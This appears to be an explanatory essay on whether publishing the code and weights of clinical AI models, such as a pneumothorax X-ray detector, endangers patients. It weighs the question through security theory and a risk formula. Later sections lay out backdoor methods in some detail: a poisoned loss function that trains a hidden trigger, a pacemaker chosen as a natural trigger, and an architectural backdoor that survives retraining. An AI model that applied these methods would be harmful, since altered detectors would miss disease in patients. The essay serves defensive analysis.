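# Security risks of publishing the source code of clinical AI models

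## What is published with a clinical AI model and who can change it

A clinical AI model is a program that takes information about a patient, such as a scan or blood results, and returns an estimate that bears on the patient's care. Most learn from past cases instead of following medical rules that a programmer wrote down. The researchers who build them often put the files online so that other groups can check the work, adapt it to their own patients or build on it. *OpenRad* (Vrettos, Papadaki and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 1,694 radiology models whose makers had published code or a ready-to-use model.

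Anyone can download these files, and the worry is that someone could alter a model so that it misses disease, then get the altered version used on patients. How serious this worry is depends on two facts. A model consists of several files that do different jobs, and the copy on a public website is separate from the one in a hospital.

### A model that flags collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall that makes the lung collapse partly or completely. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* (Taylor, Mielke and Mongan, 2018) explains why a hospital might want software to detect it. The condition can be life-threatening, but the chest X-ray on which doctors typically find it may wait in a long queue for review. A program that scores each image immediately could move the suspicious ones to the front. To train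 theirs, Taylor and colleagues had radiologists annotate 13,292 chest X-rays, of which 3,107 showed a pneumothorax.

*Open-Source Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Harish, Price and Aphinyanaphongs, 2022) lists a pneumothorax detector among the clinical models whose developers have shared source code, the human-readable instructions that define, train, load or run a model. In a typical case, a university group might train and publish such a model, and a hospital might later install it.

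The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns the brightness of each pixel into a score between 0 and 1. The score depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. A training program feeds the network an X-ray that a radiologist has labelled, compares the score with the label, and computes the loss, a number that grows as the score gets further from the right answer. It then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes this training stage from the deployment stage, in which the finished model scores new cases. The weights normally don't change during deployment. They are stored in a separate file, and a person who opens it sees only numbers.

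### The parts of a release

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how complete a model release is, lists 17 components, many of them data or documents. The code and the weights matter most to anyone who wants to alter a model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) deals with much larger general-purpose models, but its guide to what each component lets a person do applies well to the X-ray example. The table below draws on that guide.

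| Part | Its job in the X-ray model | What a person can do with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Sets the weights from labelled X-rays | Train a new model, given labelled X-rays and a suitable computer |
| Model definition (the "architecture") | Lays out the network's layers and their connections | Learn how to build a similar network |
| Weights | Store the result of training | Nothing |
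| Image-preparation code | Resizes each X-ray and rescales its pixel values | Put other X-rays into the form the model needs |
| Alert code | Compares the score with a threshold and raises a flag | See how high a score must be to raise a flag |
| Settings files | Record choices such as image size, threshold and which weights to load | Copy the developers' choices and skip the search for good ones |
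| Third-party libraries | Supply general-purpose routines, such as those of the PyTorch toolkit | Build other software; many are public already |

The weights are useless alone because they are a list of numbers and do not specify the calculations that use them. Together with the model definition, they let anyone run the model or fine-tune it (train it a little further on new examples) with very little computing power. *The Model Openness Framework* recommends keeping the two in separate files because code and data need different licences. This also lets someone replace the weights without editing the code, or vice versa.

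Releases are often partial. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama language models and the code that runs them, but not the training code (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A medical research group may instead publish training code without weights. An outsider who runs that code will not necessarily end up with the hospital's model, as Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) found in *Individual predictions matter*. They trained an open-source reimplementation of CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray model, 50 times on the same public images with the same settings, changing only the order in which the images reached the network.

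The 50 pneumothorax detectors had nearly identical AUCs, the usual measure of overall performance. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it. The average was 0.873, and 95% of the runs fell within a band 0.012 wide. But for a typical X-ray, the highest of the 50 pneumothorax scores was about 24 times the lowest.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 1,500 models and five kinds of medical image. The models were trained in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of the network's last layer. In the main set of 1,000 models, only two differed statistically significantly in accuracy from the best model in their group. Yet models in the same group disagreed on anywhere from 1.2% of images,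 in one blood-cell group, to 50%, in one breast-ultrasound group.

A person with only the code and suitable data, whether an attacker or an honest reviewer, can build a detector about as good as the hospital's but cannot work out what the hospital's detector will output for a given patient.

The code around the network deserves more attention than it usually gets. *TorchXRayVision* (2021), for example, is a library of chest X-ray models for pneumothorax and other findings, which its developers mark "NOT FOR MEDICAL USE". One of its standard models shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels and needs pixel values between −1024 and 1024, a range the developers describe as arbitrary. An installer who gets the range wrong may well receive meaningless scores that look confident.

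The library also rescales the network's output so that 0.5 is always the line between "flag" and "don't flag". For each disease, the developers find the raw score t that best separates sick from healthy in held-out test images, by maximising the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A raw score x at or below t becomes x / (2t), and one above t becomes 1 − (1 − x) / (2(1 − t)). If t is 0.2, a patient's raw score of 0.3 becomes about 0.56, and the patient is flagged. If someone changes t to 0.6, the same raw score becomes 0.25 and the patient is no longer flagged, even though the weights have not changed.

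Moving a threshold has large effects in practice too. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) studied an AI system on X-rays from a university hospital. Lowering the pneumothorax threshold from the developer's 0.208 to 0.079 increased the share of inpatient X-rays that raised an alert from 12.4% to 33.5%. In a sample of 200 inpatient images, specificity (the share of healthy cases the model correctly does not flag) fell from 90.3% to 71.4%. Sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) rose from 76% to 96%, but the sample held only about 25 real cases, so that gain could be due to chance. The researchers lowered the threshold to catch more disease, but a malicious editor would presumably raise it. They also note that vendors typically fix these thresholds and may not let users adjust them. However, anyone who has the alert code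 can set any threshold in their own copy.

### Read access and write access

Read access means being able to see and copy a model's code or weights. Write access means being able to change the copy that others download or the one that a hospital runs. Publishing gives everyone read access, so they can make and change their own copies, but it does not give anyone write access.

Many of these projects are hosted on the website GitHub, where each is stored in a repository, a folder that also keeps the history of every change. Under GitHub's *Permission levels for a personal account repository*, the owner and invited collaborators can "push" changes to the repository. A stranger who finds the university group's public repository can read it and "fork" it, which creates a second repository under the stranger's own account. GitHub's *About forks* likens a fork to an independent copy in which people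 can experiment without affecting the original. If the stranger deleted the image-preparation code or set the threshold to 0.99 in the fork, the university's repository would not change. To change the original, the stranger has to send a pull request, a proposal that the owner or a collaborator must accept. Stolen passwords and careless acceptance can still let unwanted changes in, but this is also true of private repositories.

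A fork and its original repository share stored data, so a change that someone pushes to the fork can, according to GitHub's *Forks*, be accessible from the original repository too. The change does not enter the version people ordinarily download, but it could mislead someone who trusts a link because it carries the university's name. Publication is also hard to undo, because existing public forks stay public even if the university later makes its repository private.

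The stranger can also release the fork by packaging it as a numbered version for others to download, perhaps under a name close to the original's. This is an altered copy, meaning a version of a published model that someone has changed to make it misbehave. It can harm patients only after a hospital or one of its suppliers installs it.

To install a model, somebody has to download the code and the weights, add the libraries, connect the program to the hospital's image archive and the radiologists' worklist, and set the threshold. Harish and colleagues stress that the model is only one piece of a larger production system, and that open-source code alone doesn't include the rest. At NYU Langone Health, where two of them work, part of that surrounding system monitors the models' inputs, and it raised a warning when an upgrade of the electronic health record changed them.

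Installation produces the deployed copy, whose output reaches patients, on computers that the hospital or its supplier controls. Edits to a fork on GitHub don't affect this copy, and an official update from the university has no effect until a person or an automatic process fetches it. Automatic fetching is common enough to matter. For example, *TorchXRayVision* automatically downloads its weights from GitHub to the user's machine, so anyone with write access at that address can change the weights a fresh installation uses, unless the installer checks the file against something like a signed release.

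### Tampering, misleading inputs and flaw-finding

Harish and colleagues discuss the dangers of open code in a single paragraph. They describe attackers who feed a model misleading data and then, with almost no transition, attackers who release models built to hurt patients. These two attacks have different requirements.

Tampering is an unauthorised change to a model's code, weights or settings. The altered threshold is a crude example, because users would soon notice that a detector had stopped flagging anyone. A backdoor is harder to notice because it changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (Hintersdorf and Struppek, 2023) gives the example of a checkerboard pattern in the corner of an image. A pneumothorax model with this backdoor would score ordinary X-rays correctly but return a low score for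 any X-ray with the pattern, even if it showed a collapsed lung. The attacker would have to get the altered model into use and make sure the trigger appeared in the right patient's image. An attacker could avoid the second step by choosing a trigger that occurs naturally, such as a particular kind of medical device visible on the X-ray.

An attacker can mislead the model by changing the image and leaving the model as its developers released it. Small changes to the pixels, often too slight for a person to see, can push the score across the threshold. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. Public weights make this attack much easier, because the attacker can test changes on a private copy until one works and then use the altered image against the hospital's copy. Published code without weights is less useful, because the attacker has to train a substitute model, and images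 that fool the substitute may not fool the real one. Hintersdorf and Struppek think such attacks are harder against closed models but remain possible to some extent. NIST goes further and describes black-box attacks, in which the attacker submits queries with little or no knowledge of the system, as the most practical kind. In either case, the attacker needs a way to get the altered image to the deployed copy. Verifying that the hospital is running the approved model doesn't protect against this attack, because the attack doesn't change the model.

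The flaws found in published code may have nothing to do with machine learning. For example, the program that receives X-rays from the scanner might mishandle a malformed file and let an outsider run commands on the hospital's server. Someone who reads the source may spot this mistake sooner than someone who can only probe the running system. NIST leaves attacks on the platform that hosts a model to ordinary cybersecurity, and the intruder may care only about stealing records or demanding a ransom. But an intruder who gains enough control of the server can also replace the weights or edit the threshold. Flaw-finding is the only one of the three uses of published code in which read access could help a stranger gain write access to the deployed copy, and it requires a flaw in the software the hospital actually runs.

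## The argument that published code endangers patients

Harish and colleagues warn in one sentence that attackers who have a model's source code could release models deliberately built to harm patients. They cite no source for this claim. The studies they cite just before it concern misleading inputs, and include reports of manipulated patient data that experts could not tell from genuine data. Those attacks don't alter the model, so the only support for the claim about released models is its plausibility.

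They respond in the same paragraph that open code makes such attacks transparent and allows defenders to counter them. They add that a hospital's monitoring should flag an attack immediately if done correctly.

That answer overlooks how an attacker could hide the changes. Anyone can compare an edited source file with the original line by line, but an attacker may distribute only a new weights file, which a reader would see only as numbers. The monitoring system at NYU Langone that Harish and colleagues describe watches a model's inputs. An altered pneumothorax detector receives the same X-rays as the original, so such a monitor would have nothing to flag. Watching the outputs would work better, though a backdoor that affects one patient in a thousand would barely change the daily totals. The answer is also hard to reconcile with Harish and colleagues' remark that commercial vendors mostly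 supply the surrounding system with the model, while a hospital that installs bare open-source code has to build it.

Neither the warning nor the answer comes with measurements. Splitting the argument into steps makes it easier to see which measurements would help.

### Six premises

To get from publication to a reason for withholding code, all of these have to be true:

1. Publication gives attackers an ability they lacked.
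2. Someone can change the code or weights so that the model fails selectively, on some patients and not on others.
3. The altered copy reaches a clinic.
4. The clinic's checks miss it.
5. Clinicians act on its output.
6. The added harm exceeds the benefit of openness.

The last premise is a comparison, and it can be false even if all the others are true.

Experiments can test selective failure fairly directly. Researchers would alter a medical model, then measure its accuracy on ordinary images and on images that contain the trigger. The results would support the premise if accuracy stayed about the same on the ordinary images and fell sharply on the others.

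Whether altered copies reach clinics is harder to study, because it depends on hospitals' practices. Incident reports would be the most direct evidence, but unnoticed attacks go unreported, so a lack of reports is less reassuring than it seems. Knowing where hospitals get their models would help. A hospital's security staff could also submit a harmless, marked copy to test whether the people who approve new software catch it.

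Testing the checks would require giving reviewers a mix of altered and clean copies, without telling them which is which, and counting the altered copies they miss. Half the reviewers should have the source code and half should not, since the case for openness depends on the difference between the two groups' results.

Reader studies could show whether clinicians act on false output. Radiologists would read the same X-rays with correct scores, wrong scores and no scores. If they found a collapsed lung without a score but missed it when the software gave a low one, that would suggest the false score had influenced them.

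Comparing the harms and benefits of publishing code requires a common unit, such as patients injured per year. The comparison has to include both attacks and the mistakes that outsiders caught only because they could read the code.

### What publication adds for an attacker

The first premise concerns publication. Suppose the university group from the X-ray example had published nothing. An attacker who wanted a detector that misses collapsed lungs could find another group's model through a catalogue such as OpenRad, or train one on public chest X-rays, as Zech and colleagues did. One group withholding its code therefore hinders the attacker very little. If every group withheld its code, the attacker would have more work but could still use the public images and published papers.

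Without the published weights, the attacker would find it harder to pass off a malicious model as the university's. A detector that the attacker trained separately would not match the original's scores, and anyone who ran both models on a few dozen X-rays would see the mismatch. With the weights, the attacker can start from the real model and change only its behaviour on the trigger. The weights therefore contribute more to this attack than the source code does. However, people outside the university also need the published weights to check a copy against the original.

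Withholding the source doesn't fully hide how a program works either. Vendors usually ship compiled code, which machines can run but people struggle to read. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson points out that outsiders can still inspect part of it with debugging and disassembly tools, though changing it may be difficult. Attackers can tamper with closed products too, but they have to get hold of one first.

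On this evidence, publishing the code saves attackers time and makes their attacks harder to notice, but it seldom enables attacks that were impossible before. Nobody seems to have measured how much time it saves when the target is medical AI. A test would be easy to design. Two teams of professional testers would attack the same target, with only one team able to see the code, and researchers would compare the hours each team needed.

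Easier attacks may well be more frequent. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks on software flaws spread faster and reached more of the target population after full public disclosure than after limited disclosure. Full disclosure also raised the risk of a first attack. Publishing code probably has a smaller effect, because readers of a flaw report learn where the weak spot is, while someone with only the source code still has to find one.

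### Kerckhoffs and the captured code book

People debated whether secrecy protects a system long before software existed. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* listed six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use over a long period. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and that the enemy can obtain it without causing trouble. By "the system" he meant the tables, code books and machines. The key, a short secret that the correspondents share and can change at will, must stay hidden.

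His reason was practical. If too many people hold the code book, the army could lose it in any engagement one of them takes part in, even if all of them are loyal.

The principle applies well to tampering. The important secrets there are those that give write access, such as passwords and the private keys developers use to sign releases, and their owners can replace them after a theft. The code of a product that runs in 200 hospitals, where staff and contractors come and go, is more like the code book. The principle doesn't apply to misleading inputs, because a neural network has no key. A hospital whose model's weights have leaked can't restore its protection by changing a small secret.

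Kerckhoffs's principle is to design a system as though the enemy already had the plans, which does not require publishing them. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply the security field's experience to AI in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, because the attacker first has to work out how it functions. But they object to secrecy as the main defence because it leaves flaws in place for others to find, and they think it leads to weaker designs over time.

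### Anderson's equivalence result

Anderson tried to calculate who gains from openness. In 2002 he proved, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, that under certain assumptions open and closed systems are equally secure in the long run. Most of the paper discusses how real systems depart from those assumptions.

Suppose each random test of a program has a small chance q of exposing a particular bug. The chance that the bug survives t tests is e^(−qt), and the next test then exposes it with chance q, so the bug contributes q × e^(−qt) to the risk of a failure on that test. Testers soon find and remove common bugs, and very rare bugs contribute little because they almost never appear. Anderson shows that in a large program the total over all bugs is about K/t, where the constant K depends on the quality of the original code, so doubling the testing halves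 the risk. (If the density of bugs with rate q is about K/q, this total is the integral of K × e^(−qt) over all q.)

If closing the source makes every bug λ times harder to find, t tests by the defenders find only as many bugs as t/λ tests did before. More bugs remain, so an attacker who could read the source would succeed at the rate λK/t. But the attacker can't read the source either and works λ times more slowly, which brings the rate back to K/t.

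Suppose the defenders run 10,000 tests, with K = 1 and λ = 5, the top of the range that Anderson quotes for mature software. With open code, an attacker's next attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. With closed code, the defenders' tests are equivalent to only 2,000, so an attacker who had the source would have a 1 in 2,000 chance. An attacker without the source is five times slower, so the chance is again 1 in 10,000.

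By the same algebra, if developers test with the source and attackers work without it, the chance falls to 1 in 50,000, which is the vendor's case for secrecy. Anderson answers that a large commercial product also goes out to perhaps tens of thousands of trial users who lack the source, and that their testing soon far exceeds what the developers did in-house. This seems doubtful for a pneumothorax detector that a vendor sells to a few dozen hospitals. Without a large pool of testers, the vendor might keep much of the advantage. Publishing the source late raises the chance instead. If testers without the source ran all 10,000 tests and the vendor then publishes the code, attackers who read it start at 1 in 2,000, and the rate falls only as people find and fix the backlog of flaws.

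Anderson assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent, that people discover them at random, and that developers fix each one as soon as someone finds it. Several of these assumptions seem doubtful for clinical AI.

Anderson's theorem is about bugs that developers left by accident and that people find at random. A backdoor doesn't fit that assumption, because the attacker already knows the trigger and can choose one that ordinary testing is unlikely to hit. The defender could run ten times as many random tests and gain almost nothing. The theorem therefore applies to intruders who look for flaws in the software around a model, and much less to people who release altered copies of the model.

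It is also doubtful that flaws are independent, since many models rely on the same few libraries and a flaw in one library affects every model that uses it. Anderson gives the example of related flaws in the security processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry paid attention to these processors. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many others followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had kept away both attackers and the people who would have reported the weaknesses.

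Attackers also have an advantage that does not depend on openness. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one and would find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours would find about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that they include the attacker's bug is about 1 in 1,000.

Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier, who argues that open source improves security only when people study the code and developers fix the problems promptly. An obscure repository for a single hospital's model might have no readers, in which case publishing the code would not make it more secure.

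### Swire on when secrecy works

Anderson's attackers all work at a steady rate. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) looks instead at how attackers learn. Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief privacy counsellor, starts with the example of a pit in a path, hidden under leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it won't catch the next one if the first gets a warning out. Secrecy helps most when an attacker gets one attempt, learns little from it and can't tell anyone else. It helps least with popular packaged software, because attackers can easily try one thing after another on their own copies and then post whatever works.

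*Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004), a mailing-list exchange with Swire, is relevant to hospitals. It records the objection that an attacker needs only one copy of any program and can run it as often as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't so when the software runs on someone else's system and the attacker has no continuous access to it.

Swire's reply applies to a closed model that runs only inside a hospital. An outsider has few chances to test a manipulated X-ray on it, and someone may notice the failed attempts. If the weights are public, the attacker can test images privately as often as needed. Keeping one model secret does much less to stop someone from spreading an altered copy of another, because they can easily try again. If nobody downloads the first copy, they can upload a second under a different name.

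Swire also distinguishes the pit, which trespassers discover by falling in, from a hidden camera, which they may walk past many times without noticing. A hospital could apply this distinction by installing open code but keeping its own test X-rays private, so that an attacker can't tune the altered copy to pass the test.

Swire later turned these ideas into a grid, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. One axis is how much disclosure helps attackers, and the other is how much it helps defenders. The open-source view suits cases where attackers gain little and defenders gain a lot, and military secrecy suits the reverse. Published clinical weights probably help both, which makes them one of the harder cases.

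In Swire's account, disclosure helps defenders more when a system has many separate users, there is no way to inform only the friendly ones, and no one has the authority to make them all install a fix. Hospitals fit this description fairly well. But advocates of openness also assume that disclosure spreads effective defences, and a published fix protects patients only in hospitals where someone installs it.

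### Hospitals that patch slowly

Hospitals often take a long time to install software fixes (patches). Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022), in *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, studied an Australian state health agency and the American company that patched its 1,500 servers. They analysed 132 delayed tasks over more than four years. Poor coordination was the most common cause, and most of the delays arose while staff were installing the patches. Upgrading an old web browser took 11 months and installing a round of missing service packs took 12, though each was planned to take one week. The study covered only tasks that ran late, so it shows how long delays can last but not how common they are.

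Broader figures support this. Security Magazine reports that health-care organisations had fixed 57.4% of the serious problems found in penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into an organisation's systems. This ranked them 11th of 13 industries. The median time to fix a serious problem was 58 days, but the half-life was 244 days, presumably because the half-life also counts problems that are still open. Healthcare Innovation's *Healthcare Raises the Bar on Medical Device Security, But Vulnerabilities Remain* covers a 2026 industry survey in which 28% of organisations were running devices that the manufacturer no longer supported.

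Anderson's assumption of immediate repair fails here, which can give attackers the advantage. When developers repair public code, the repository's history shows exactly what they changed. An attacker can read the change and try to exploit the flaw at every hospital that hasn't installed the repair. Anderson mentions a more general argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla. If bugs are numerous and unrelated, removing one barely strengthens the systems that get the patch, while the announcement makes unpatched systems trivial to attack.

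Slow patching is a problem for closed products too. Anderson wrote in the early 2000s that most network attacks used flaws for which a patch already existed. Swire doubted that a vendor could tell thousands of customers how to repair a flaw without attackers hearing of it too. The browser that took 11 months to upgrade in Australia was Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which is closed source. So slow patching makes openness riskier than in Anderson's model, but it is hard to say how much riskier it is than secrecy.

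A hospital that takes months to install updates will also take months to install a maliciously altered copy of a model, and by then somebody may have warned about it. But if the hospital is already running the altered copy, it will be just as slow to replace it, and the copy will stay in use long after the warning.

### Calculating the added risk

A developer who is deciding whether to publish needs to know the added risk, which is the harm to expect with publication minus the harm to expect without it. Let A be the number of attempts per year to get an altered copy into use, R the share of attempts that reach a clinic, and M the share of those copies that the checks miss. Let C be the chance that clinicians act on the false output, and H the number of patients who come to harm if they do. With the subscript 1 for published code and 0 for withheld code,

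added risk = (A₁ × R₁ × M₁ − A₀ × R₀ × M₀) × C × H

C and H are outside the bracket on the assumption that a radiologist who sees a wrong score will react the same way whether or not the code is public. A is a yearly rate, and R and M are probabilities.

The figures below are invented.

| | Attempts per year (A) | Share reaching a clinic (R) | Share missed (M) | Undetected copies per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
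| Published | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.0015 |
| Withheld | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.0015 |

Publication doubles the number of attempts here, but outside readers halve the share that the checks miss. Both rows give one undetected copy in roughly 670 years, so publication adds no risk. Evidence that publication attracts attackers therefore can't show whether it endangers patients without evidence about detection.

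The result is sensitive to how much outside readers reduce the missed share. If they reduce it only from 0.6 to 0.5, published code gives 0.0025 undetected copies a year, and publication increases the risk. If they reduce it to 0.2, the figure is 0.0010 and publication makes patients safer. In general, publication lowers the risk when M₁/M₀ is smaller than (A₀ × R₀)/(A₁ × R₁).

The example also keeps R the same in both rows, which may favor the case for openness. Hospitals and suppliers that are used to downloading models from public websites are probably easier to reach with an altered copy. If publication doubled R to 0.10, it would have to cut the missed share from 0.6 to 0.15 to keep the overall risk from rising. But the extra attackers publication attracts may be mostly amateurs, in which case A would rise and R would fall.

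The factors also depend on one another. M has to be the share missed among copies that reach a clinic, and attackers who get that far are likely to be skilled, so their backdoors are harder to detect. A miss rate measured on crude backdoors in a laboratory would then be too low for the formula.

The sixth premise concerns harm to patients, so the number of undetected copies must be multiplied by C and H. If readers reduce the missed share only to 0.5, publication adds 0.0010 undetected copies a year. If clinicians then act on the false output half the time (C = 0.5) and 20 patients come to harm when they do (H = 20), the added risk is 0.0010 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.01 patients a year, or one patient per century. Publication would be worthwhile if it prevented even slightly more harm than that. If a thousand hospitals automatically fetched the same altered copy and each had 20 such patients, the added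 risk would be ten patients a year.

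## Altering the code from which a model is trained

The case for withholding code assumes that someone can make a medical model fail on some patients while it still works for everyone else. A hospital might hope to prevent this by training the model itself. It could download the university group's code, ignore the published weights, and train a new pneumothorax detector on its own X-rays, labelled by its own radiologists. Nobody outside the hospital would have touched the images, the labels or the computer.

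If a hospital trains a model with an altered copy of published code, the model can contain a backdoor even if all the training data are clean. An attacker can change how the code calculates the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, or change the model definition, which lays out the network's layers.

### A hidden task in the loss calculation

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) planted backdoors by code poisoning, changing training code so that whoever runs it produces a backdoored model. They changed only the part that computes the loss.

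The altered program computes the ordinary loss for each X-ray, as an honest one would. It also makes a copy of the X-ray in memory, adds the trigger to the copy and gives it the label the attacker wants. It computes a second loss for the copy and passes on a weighted sum of the two:

ℓ = α₀ × L(θ(x), y) + α₁ × L(θ(x\*), y\*)

Here x is the X-ray, y is the radiologist's label and θ(x) is the network's score. L is whatever formula the program normally uses to compare a score with a label. The first term is therefore the ordinary loss. In the second term, x\* is the copy with the trigger and y\* is the attacker's label, which in the X-ray example would always be "no pneumothorax". The weights α₀ and α₁ set how much each task counts. They are never negative, and they add up to 1. (An optional third term is meant to hide the backdoor from detection tools.)

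Suppose the X-ray shows a collapsed lung and the network scores it 0.9, with or without the trigger. If L is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label, a common choice, the ordinary loss is −ln(0.9), or about 0.11. The hidden loss is −ln(0.1), or about 2.30, because the attacker labels the patient healthy. If both weights are 0.5, the program reports a loss of about 1.20. The easiest way for the network to lower that loss is to learn that the trigger means "healthy". Once it scores the copy with the trigger 0.05 and the original still 0.9, the combined loss is only about 0.08.

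The rest of the training program works normally, because it has no way of telling that the number it receives covers two tasks.

The attacker doesn't need to see the hospital's X-rays, because the altered code receives each batch of images and labels when the hospital runs it. The code also receives the network, so it can compute the hidden loss without the attacker knowing the weights. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. Their attacker does know the task, the kinds of network people use for it and roughly what the data look like. The attacker needs some knowledge of the images to choose a suitable trigger. White pixels make a poor trigger in photographs of the Arctic, for instance, and a small white mark might work just as badly on an X-ray full of bright bone and metal.

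An inspection of the hospital's image folder would find nothing wrong, because the marked copies exist only in memory while training runs.

### Balancing the two tasks

A blind attacker has difficulty choosing the weights α₀ and α₁, which matter because the ordinary task and the hidden task require opposite answers for a marked X-ray of a collapsed lung. If α₁ is too small, the network may never learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the detector may be so poor that the hospital discards it. The right balance depends on the data and the network, and the attacker can neither measure the result nor correct the weights after the code is released. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that when two tasks conflict, there may be no fixed pair of weights that works best.

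Their code therefore recalculates the weights on the two losses during training, using an existing method for teaching a network several tasks at once. For each task, it computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the network's weights raises that task's loss fastest, and how steep the rise is. It then chooses α₀ and α₁ to make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible. Unless that sum is zero, moving the network's weights a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers both losses.

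The evidence that fixed weights fail is weaker than the argument. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared fixed and recalculated weights on a network that reads two-digit numbers and has two hidden tasks, multiplying the digits and adding them. With three equal, fixed weights, the network read 94.5% of numbers correctly and did the hidden tasks with 94.0% and 93.1% accuracy. Recalculated weights gave 96.0%, 95.5% and 95.2%. The paper's text reports a gain of 3% or more on the ordinary task, but the difference between these figures is only 1.5 points. Fixed weights can work, as equal ones did here, but an attacker who had to guess them for an unfamiliar hospital could be less lucky.

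### What poisoned code did in experiments

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the attack on photographs, handwritten numbers and film reviews. In the table, each arrow leads from a model trained with clean code to one trained with altered code.

| Ordinary task | Trigger | Hidden task | Accuracy on ordinary task | Accuracy on hidden task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a photo (trained from scratch) | Pattern of nine pixels | Answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
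| Name the object in a photo (fine-tuned) | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Name the object in a photo (fine-tuned) | A toy in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Read a two-digit number | Pattern of pixels | Multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Count the faces in a photo | One pixel | Identify a person | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judge whether a film review is positive | The name "Ed Wood" | Answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

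Across these cases, performance on the ordinary task dropped by at most 0.4 percentage points. A hospital could easily attribute that to chance, since results also vary between training runs with unaltered code. The object-naming results are also somewhat informative because the task is hard, with 1,000 categories. It uses about 1.3 million training images, far more than most hospitals could collect for one condition.

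The face-counting model had a different kind of backdoor. It normally reported how many people were in a picture, but with the trigger, the same five possible answers indicated which of four chosen people was present. These identifications were right only 62% of the time, but nobody had designed the network to recognise anyone.

The film review example is the most relevant to medicine because the attacker didn't have to alter the input to the trained model. During training, the altered code inserted the name of Ed Wood, a director reputed to be the worst of all time, at random places in reviews and labelled the results positive. The trained model then misclassified genuine reviews as positive when their writers, unaware of the backdoor, triggered it by mentioning him while complaining about another film.

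The natural trigger for a pneumothorax detector could be a particular model of pacemaker. The attacker could influence which patients were affected only by choosing a device that some group of patients tends to have.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that a natural trigger has to be rare, since the model can't do both its intended task and the attacker's well on inputs that contain it. Suppose a detector catches 90% of collapsed lungs, and the pacemaker chosen as the trigger appears in 2% of those cases. If the model misses all of the cases with the pacemaker, its overall sensitivity falls to 88.2%. If the attacker chose something visible in 40% of cases instead, sensitivity would fall to 54%, and the hospital would almost certainly notice.

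Inserting a pacemaker into an X-ray is also much harder than inserting a name into a sentence. The altered code would need either enough training images that already contain the device or a way to draw a convincing one, though a crude drawing may be enough. In the toy experiment, the code represented the toy with green and yellow rectangles, and the researchers then tested the model on photographs they had taken of a real toy in a zoo. It is not known whether such simple shapes would also work for metal implants on a grey image.

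### A backdoor in the model definition

Code poisoning leaves its backdoor in the model's weights, so a hospital that suspected one could remove it by resetting the weights to random values and retraining with clean code. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, built a backdoor that survives this retraining because it is part of the network's structure.

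Normally each layer of a network works on the output of the layer before it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues added a path that runs from the original image straight to a late layer and skips everything in between. On this path sits a trigger detector, a short calculation that gives a value near zero for an ordinary image and a very large one when the trigger is present. If h(x) stands for the values that the late layer would normally pass on for image x, and d(x) for the detector's output, the altered layer passes on

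h(x) + d(x)

For an ordinary image, this is almost the same as h(x), and the network works normally. When the trigger is present, the large added value far outweighs what the earlier layers computed from the image, so the final answer depends little on the image's contents.

The trigger was a black-and-white checkerboard, three pixels by three, in the bottom left corner of the image. The detector measures how much of each small patch of the image is very bright and how much is very dark, then multiplies the two measurements. A plain white or plain black patch scores low because one of the two measurements is low.

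The path has to start at the original image because, after several layers whose weights the attacker doesn't know, there may be no reliable way to detect the checkerboard.

Retraining leaves the backdoor in place because the detector consists of fixed operations, with no weights to reset or adjust. Training could still cancel the detector indirectly, if the rest of the network learned to subtract its output. But the network would learn this only if the detector fired repeatedly on the training images, and a precise detector almost never fires on clean images.

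### Accuracy before and after retraining

Bober-Irizar and colleagues first tested the design on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The altered model classified 80.2% of ordinary images correctly but only 10.0% of images with the trigger, the rate expected from random guessing. An unaltered model scored 81.4% on ordinary images and 77.8% on images with the trigger, so the trigger itself has little effect on accuracy.

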